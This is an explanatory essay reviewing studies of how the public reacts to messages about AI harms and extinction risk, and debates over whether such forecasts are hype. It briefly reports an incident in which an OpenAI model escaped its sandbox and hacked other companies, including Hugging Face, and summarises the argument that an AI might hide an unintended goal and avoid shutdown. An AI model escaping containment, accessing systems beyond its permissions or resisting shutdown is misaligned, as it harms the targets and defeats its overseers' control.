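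Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating everything as very important, which they often do on an ordinary scale. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message that people picked equally often as best and worst scores zero.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

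The ranking doesn't simply follow how close a harm is to daily life. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above both inequality and mental health, although they are at least as deadly and remote from most people's experience. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health average rose to zero when one message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, was excluded. One badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

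The test was meant to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But respondents only compared messages with each other, so "potential to mobilise" means that a message did well against seventeen others. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of them could give the same answers as someone who would never sign one. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also cast doubt on the winning message, because participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

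People are also poor judges of which messages will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite climate messages. When the researchers tested the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told them what to do worked better.

### Why the rankings disagree

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It ran a randomised trial of eleven arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults, described in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Environmental damage made people most willing to act and extinction made them least willing. Jobs, which won the American test, scored far below the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the lab's index scores as 100 for the environment, 58 for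 jobs, 38 for relationships and 14 for extinction. The lab probably set the top score to 100, so the scores show how the arguments compare with each other, not the percentage of people each one moved.

More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign.

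A third ranking puts different concerns at the top. *What's scaring people about AI?* (2026), by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated their concern about sixteen possible problems from 0 to 4. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, while jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a script worked with all four groups when it started with present problems, moved on to emerging ones and ended with future catastrophes and what the government should do.

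| Study | Who took part | What they did | What did best | How catastrophe did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Picked the most and least compelling messages | Jobs, then children | Existential risk last of six themes |
| Travis M. | 403 Americans | Rated how concerned they were | Misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | Superintelligence 13th of 16 |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 Britons | Read arguments and reported willingness to act | Environment | Extinction last of 11 |
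| Engagious | American focus groups, by sex and ideology | Reacted to a script as they heard it | Present, then emerging, then future problems | Plausible after a real incident |

The rankings differ partly because the researchers left out some concerns. The environment ranked first in Britain, but neither American ranking included it. Travis M. had no separate item on children's safety, and Trippenbach and colleagues had none on scams or misinformation.

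The studies also asked about different things. People who are worried don't always have a way to act. Someone may be very worried about deepfakes and not know whom to complain to, while someone worried about a data centre can ask the council to refuse it planning permission. Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most closely linked to action, ahead of fear and anxiety, and it is easier to be angry with a company that wants to use the town's water than with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

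The samples differed too. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted theirs to resemble the American population, while Travis M. recruited people through an online platform. Social Change Lab ran its trial in another country and a different year.

The wording also matters. It may explain why "AI relationships" came fifteenth of sixteen in Travis M.'s list, even though Seismic found that 60% worry about AI's effect on relationships. His description was about people who bond with AI companions, which respondents may see as those people's own business. In Seismic's poll, 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

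Extinction or superintelligence placed low in all three rankings, and that agreement is the best evidence for starting with other topics. But superintelligence's thirteenth place makes people sound less worried than they were. On average they were more than "somewhat concerned" about it, and many of the scores below the top three were too close to tell apart.

Personal relevance doesn't explain people's worries very well either. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, the technical version of the Clearer Thinking study, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 35% about its effects on their own lives. People may still need a personal reason to act, but campaigners who only want to raise concern don't have to show each listener how AI will hurt them.

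An imagined harm can be more persuasive than a present one. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a comparison of several stories about AI, most of them from news reports. The most compelling was a made-up story about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. A campaigner could apply this to existential risk by describing what happens to one person instead of to eight billion.

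### Leading up to catastrophe

Engagious's script included catastrophic risks, but it began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising. It then covered a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, it covered humans using AI to cause mass harm or seize control, and AI itself becoming a threat.

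In the first round, in July, the script tried to make catastrophe plausible by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the quotes with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that people stopped seeing talk of future risks as fearmongering.

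This is encouraging for anyone who wants to tell the public about superintelligence, because it suggests people will listen if they first hear about something that really happened. It also goes against the worry that science fiction makes the risk look silly. The August script acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* themselves.

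But Engagious gives no group sizes or scores, and it changed several things at once. In the August script, it acknowledged the resemblance to science fiction and dropped an argument that AI makes people stupid, which users didn't believe about themselves. Either change might have helped. Engagious also doesn't report testing a script that opened with the escaped model, so the tests can't show that present harms have to come first.

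### Where the support goes

A campaign about jobs or water can succeed completely and do nothing about superintelligence. In a hypothetical example, a message about water gets 1,000 people to write to their representatives, and a message about extinction gets 150. The water message does more to prevent extinction only if over 15% of the pressure it creates goes toward measures that reduce that risk.

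Campaigns against data centres suggest that winning on present harms might do little to limit what AI can do. Some 71% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Waging Nonviolence describes campaigners in Uruguay who went to court and learned that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google agreed to make it smaller and to stop using water for cooling, and the project went ahead. That was a victory for people short of water, but it put no limits on what AI could do. In the Netherlands, a campaign against a Meta data centre led to national rules that confine the largest centres to two sites but don't restrict what companies build there.

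Blocking data centres could still slow AI down. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of American construction in 2025. People who want more time to make AI safe might welcome that. But a company that loses in one town can try another town or country without making its models any safer.

Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that this problem would spoil a broad movement. Most people would join because of jobs, inequality, the environment or a general dislike of technology companies, and those concerns would come to determine its goals. Politicians would then learn they could win its approval with any law that looked tough on AI, even one that did nothing about extreme risks. He adds that useful safety policies keep changing as the technology does. A movement that had demanded a halt at the level of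 GPT-4, for example, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand, and its members might see any change as a betrayal.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this and warn that campaigns could stall at parental controls or age limits for chatbots. That has partly happened. After lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI, which makes AI companions, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. These measures may protect children, but they do little to prepare anyone for superintelligence.

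Advocates of starting with present harms propose using public anger about those harms to build support for broader rules. A parent who wants to know why nobody tested whether a chatbot was safe for vulnerable teenagers could support compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could also help with more dangerous models. But a safety test for chatbots wouldn't automatically check whether a model can escape its developer's control, so the law would have to require that check.

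*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a law with much wider duties for online platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that support can spread beyond the original harm. But the Act spread from one online harm to others, and those are much more alike than social media and superintelligence.

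People's worries tend to go together. The average correlation between pairs of the sixteen concerns in Travis M.'s study was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Someone who worries about scams is therefore more likely than average to worry about superintelligence. This doesn't show that making people more worried about scams would make them more worried about superintelligence. Some respondents may also give high ratings to everything.

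The better evidence for a coalition is that people can support the same law for different reasons. Engagious found that its participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such measures to "more regulation" in general. If this holds outside a focus group, campaigners don't have to persuade everyone of their forecast before asking for a law based on it.

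Congress has already seen one such coalition. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Leicht credits popular opposition, which reached the Senate through figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The demand was precise, and people could support it out of concern for children, workers or the survival of humanity. But they only had to agree to block a proposal, and a coalition like this would find it harder to agree on what a new law should contain.

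Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will inevitably deal with AI, and that the groups that organise will shape what it does. Leicht still prefers separate groups with narrow aims, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Members of such groups want exactly what they ask for, so nobody can accuse them of hiding a bigger fear. They also have no particular reason to talk about superintelligence.

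## The view that the forecasts are hype

Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labour, also wants less talk of superintelligence, because he thinks the story is untrue and makes AI companies rich. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026), he points out that "artificial intelligence" was a sales term from the start. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined it, said in 1973 that he had been trying to raise money for a 1956 summer study when he came up with the term, and a drier proposal had already failed. Merchant thinks today's companies are doing the same with trillions of dollars at stake. By September 2026, he writes, the story that AI might kill everyone was winning out over President Trump's story of AI as a source of American power, and it left OpenAI and Anthropic "poised for maximal profit".

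*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) lists what Merchant thinks people should fear instead, including mass surveillance, AI systems that hack other companies, machine-generated kill lists and software that firms buy to replace workers. He argues that people can stop AI from doing these things because people designed and directed it to do them. In his view, talk of an all-powerful machine is bad for workers because it makes a company's decisions look like a force of nature.

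The science writer Philip Ball blames the industry more directly. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argued that AI companies had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He said they drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines, encouraged the belief that a few brilliant men were building something the rest of us couldn't understand, and presented technical progress as inevitable. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow", and Ball thinks the industry had spent years preparing the public to react like that. He would rather challenge the framing than argue over the percentage, and he objects to journalists who assume that the people who make AI must know best what it will do.

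That last objection is a good one, because someone who can train a language model has no special knowledge of labour markets, war or politics, and most forecasts of upheaval depend on all three. But Ball's refusal to discuss the numbers is a weakness, because if the risk were 10%, it would matter very little who had framed the question.

Critics who call the forecasts hype often treat three claims as one: that the forecasts are false, that the people making them are insincere, and that publicizing them does harm whether or not they are true. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a forecaster's sincerity doesn't determine whether the forecast is right.

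### How the forecasts have done

Some critics say flatly that the forecasts are false. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says OpenAI and Anthropic aren't able to create superintelligent AI. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, called the end-of-humanity scenarios "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He worries more about cybersecurity and who is liable when an AI product does damage.

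In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. He is replying to the usual warning, which goes back to Bostrom, that an AI might pick up a goal nobody intended, hide it, and then seek resources and avoid shutdown to achieve it. Seymour says researchers see a regular pattern in a model's outputs and call the pattern a goal. In his view, that label can't cause anything, so it can't give rise to further goals such as self-preservation.

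The argument is weak where it moves from "only a label" to "can't cause anything". A chess program doesn't want to win in any human sense, but it will still capture its opponent's queen. Similarly, the OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, whatever we call its reasons. Something inside each system produces its pattern of behavior, and what matters for safety is whether that pattern continues in new situations.

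Nobody can check a forecast of extinction yet, but people have also made many smaller forecasts about AI. If the field were mostly hype, those should have been too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that most had been too low.

| What Todd scored | Forecast | Outcome |
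|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
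| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Todd thinks that anyone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in maths, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given that progress a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

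He isn't a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he is partly marking his own work, although he marks some of it harshly. Four of the six rows also concern maths or software. Computers can check answers in both, which makes it easier to train AI on them, so these four results are closer to one success than to four. (Revenue is a shaky measure too, because AI companies count sales through partners differently.)

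"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most of the other tests, though their forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, they expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' revenue. So people who followed AI closely got 2025 roughly right, with errors in both directions. This is less favorable to the optimists than Todd's headline, but it still doesn't fit the view that the forecasts are hype.

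The company heads' forecasts do worse when judged by their deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted four as missed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample. But Todd and the website differ mostly in how they score a forecast that comes true late, and the delay should matter to anyone who has to plan around a date.

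### What the scores leave out

Almost everything Todd scored is about what AI can do or how much money it earns, while the public argument is mainly about jobs, growth and safety. He had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. But most other forecasters expected the same, so that result doesn't show whose forecasts are better. It is consistent with an upheaval in 2029 or with none at all.

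An older forecasting record suggests caution. A study published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the site Metaculus, which offered cash prizes for accuracy, had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

Daniel Kokotajlo's much-praised sketch of the years up to 2026 shows a similar pattern. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) checks it claim by claim. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then AI agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong to expect a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, each with its own services. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake when it predicted that China would have centralised its AI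 labs by the middle of 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo's explanation is that capabilities follow fairly steady trends that a forecaster can extrapolate, and politics doesn't. Hinton's best-known failed forecast also fits this explanation. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did, but hospitals kept hiring them. Someone who correctly forecasts what a machine can do may still have little idea who will lose a job, or when.

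The forecasts of AI's abilities over the past two years were therefore not hype, but the forecasts of social upheaval still might be, since forecasters have a smaller and less accurate track record on that subject.

### Do the speakers mean it?

Merchant calls the industry's warnings "doom marketing", a way to impress investors, customers and governments with the power of a product. Serazio (2026) explains in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that software powerful enough to wipe out civilisation sounds capable of handling your work emails. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Another version of this view is that the companies want what economists call regulatory capture: strict rules that only they can afford to follow, which would shut out smaller competitors.

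If companies warned about AI in order to sell it, we would expect people with nothing to sell to be less alarmed, and employees to lose interest in the danger once they leave. We would expect the warnings to start when there is a product to promote. We would also expect companies to use them in advertisements, and to go quiet when they attract regulators.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, goes through much of this evidence. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Those figures cover everyone in the survey, so they don't establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders worry just as much as company staff. But they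 are hard to explain as marketing. (They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because these are the same researchers who put the first famous maths problem at about 2054.)

Alexander also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's top prize with Yann LeCun in 2018 for their work on neural networks. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Bengio, a university professor, is the better example. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts. However, he has a commercial reason to doubt his rivals' language models.

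People who risked or gave up money are even more convincing. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, and Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off much of this criticism, probably gave up millions. Few people would trade a fortune for a chance at fame and a career in a growing field of nonprofits, though it is possible, as a cynic could argue, that these two did.

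The timing doesn't fit the marketing explanation either. Amodei was already debating the risk of destruction by superintelligence in a documented discussion in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, so Brockman, at least, did not think safety was good for business.

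Serazio's own research also counts against the simple version of the theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and entrepreneurial success. They show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Companies don't seem to talk about extinction when they advertise to customers. In April, OpenAI's policy chief asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric.

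Perhaps the warnings are aimed at investors. One place to check is Anthropic's filing for its first public sale of shares, in October 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the filing lists among its risks Amodei's reputation and the possibility that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these some of the most extreme risk factors ever to appear in such a filing. But American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and investors can sue over what they leave out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows how thorough the disclosure was. These pages are a poor sales pitch, and they don't tell us much about what anyone at the company believes.

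The evidence for the regulatory capture theory is mixed. SB 1047 would have burdened the biggest companies and spared small ones, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. That position could reflect either regulatory capture or moderate support for a safety law.

The better critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour writes that people like Coxon believe what they say, Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". This form of the hype argument is much harder to refute. Investors prefer founders who think AI will be enormously powerful, so those founders get the funding and publicity. The public then hears mostly from believers, even if all of them are honest. That is a reason to give less weight to how often we hear the forecasts,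 but it doesn't count against Bengio's reasons for making one.

Whether the warnings help sales is a separate question, which researchers could study by looking at subscriptions, or at the share prices of listed companies that depend on AI, in the days after a prominent warning.

### Harm without dishonesty

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of future AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI does now. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects opposition to AI and attempts to regulate it, and Seymour says it distracts from damage AI is already doing. The resentment behind this view goes back to at least 2022. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that year in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had thought the two fields were more or less the same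 until he learned that they "despise each other".

The hypothesis comes in two forms. The first is that stories about extinction draw attention away from other topics, so a newspaper that gives them a page has less room for surveillance. This assumes that the total space for AI stays about the same, but a frightening story might lead editors to assign more reporters to the whole subject. Researchers have run experiments to test the effect on individual readers. The second is that the forecasts give technology companies more power. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who say that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep us safe from it. Governments that believe them may give their companies contracts, seats on advisory boards and rules written to suit them.

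The argument about power can hold even if everyone is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. A sincere campaigner against extinction could similarly support a law that OpenAI backs for commercial gain. She can best guard against this by looking closely at who would profit from the particular law she supports.

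Some fierce opponents of the industry think the extinction story could hurt it. Merchant, who doesn't believe AI will exterminate anyone, writes that the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies, because people already distrust them over data centres, jobs and their executives' conduct. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' own warnings against them. If such warnings can lead people to oppose the industry, they don't always distract from its present conduct, and Merchant's two September essays are in some tension.

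### Right about the direction

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts the boldest forecasts but thinks many of their critics are being careless. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) breaks what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

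Williams broadly accepts the direction of each prediction but doubts its speed and scale. He expects AI to help build AI, to become more capable and to change society a great deal. He thinks self-improvement may be slower than predicted, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the changes to society more gradual.

He calls this responsible scepticism, and he has rules for it. A responsible sceptic admits that AI is improving quickly, and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete or say it can't do things it already does. She also doesn't announce that progress is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Seymour comes close to breaking these rules with the thermostat.

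Williams names Arvind Narayanan and Steven Pinker as responsible sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term is not meant to belittle AI. They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so that a person can take the first seriously without believing in the second.

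One of Williams's general reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest and fastest change in human history needs extraordinary evidence. The forecast also depends on three predictions all coming true, which gives a sceptic another reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives the first prediction an even chance, and each later one an even chance if those before it come true. She would then think the superintelligence perspective is probably wrong, but still see a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of living through what it predicts.

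Forecasts that start from the assumption that "crazy things rarely happen" have a poor recent record in AI, as Williams's own examples show. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both results concern AI's capabilities, though, not its effects on society.

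Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the people they doubt might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do. His conclusion rules out laughing at the forecasts, but "directionally correct" is a fairly low standard for a forecast that someone has to act on. A government that expects most office work to disappear over thirty years can let older workers retire and steer younger ones into other work, but one that expects this to happen in three years has to find incomes for millions of people in the middle of their careers.

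## Whether arguments change beliefs about AI

Williams asks sceptics to take seriously forecasts that they doubt. Researchers can test whether people do so after hearing the case by choosing at random who reads a warning about AI, then asking everybody the same questions. Because the choice is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the text.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

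In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on individual readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). They registered their hypotheses in advance to avoid picking out convenient results afterwards.

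One group of participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

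The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
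| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The five headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing, which is a reasonable effect for five headlines. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms is a drop of 0.42 in how much people thought those harms would matter. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment had more participants and found a slight rise instead, so the drop was probably due to chance.

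People rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. Taken literally, that means the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. People probably used the top of the scale for anything that sounded bad, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these ratings.

Ratings can also miss distraction, because people have limited attention but can still rate every danger nine out of ten. A stricter test would give each participant an imaginary $100 to divide among AI problems, and check whether the extinction headlines took money away from bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their first two experiments, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

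Hoes said only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that people who discuss distant dangers don't automatically become less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this for individual readers but leaves open the effects on funding, the choice of experts and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible. An official who has time to draft only one AI bill this year faces a trade-off between distant and current dangers that survey respondents don't.

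*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines this larger version of the hypothesis. One form assumes that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk had attracted money, it wouldn't necessarily have distracted anyone from present harms. The paper finds the complaint about technology executives more plausible, since those who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well draw attention away from what their products do now, though they could do that without mentioning extinction.

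So the distraction hypothesis looks wrong about ordinary readers. For governments and funders it is mostly untested, and an online survey won't settle it.

### Telling people when

In 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether information about automation would change people's political views. Americans often blame immigration and trade for lost jobs, so she gave them evidence that automation was the bigger threat. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people in all three studies kept their views on immigration and trade. They did form a more accurate idea of the threat from automation. But the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), a summary of her paper, quotes her as finding no increase in support for policies that would prepare workers for automation.

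Zhang returned to the subject in March 2024 with Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing what the AI Futures Project does, because it varied the forecast date. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of the three was given a different date for the arrival of this "transformative AI", either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date.

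*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that its three forecasts, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment, but that a nearer date didn't generally raise concern more than a distant one. The forecasts also didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

UC Merced's news article on the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because readers found it more credible. (The article also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which the study's abstract contradicts.) If so, a forecaster who sincerely expects an upheaval next year will have trouble persuading people, because fewer people believe more urgent forecasts. Menon and Zhang didn't measure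 how credible people found each date, so this explanation is a guess. Less than a month of 2026 is left and there is no mass unemployment, so the people who weren't worried by the 2026 forecast were right.

The study could also have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size can easily miss a difference of five percentage points, though a campaign that changed the views of 5% of Americans would be a great success.

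### When worry and policy come apart

A larger experiment complicates the conclusion that arguments change what people expect but not what they want governments to do. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised some policies of each kind.

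Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to give job losses as a reason. So a few paragraphs can change whether people want the government to act, but they didn't make people more likely to think they would lose their own jobs.

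The wish was vague, however. When Battiston and colleagues asked which policies people preferred, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Even the optimistic statement had this effect, so reading about the subject may have been enough to make people more willing to endorse policies in a survey. The pessimistic statement raised support for a tax on robots more than the optimistic one did, which is consistent with its content.

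The researchers also offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% of the sample did. The optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, by 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, which says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential", might therefore mislead someone into thinking that a warning would make people less willing to act.

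These effects do not seem to have lasted. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy. The follow-up was probably large enough to detect the original effects if they had survived in full, but it could have missed effects half that size. The political context also changed between the surveys, as Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell.

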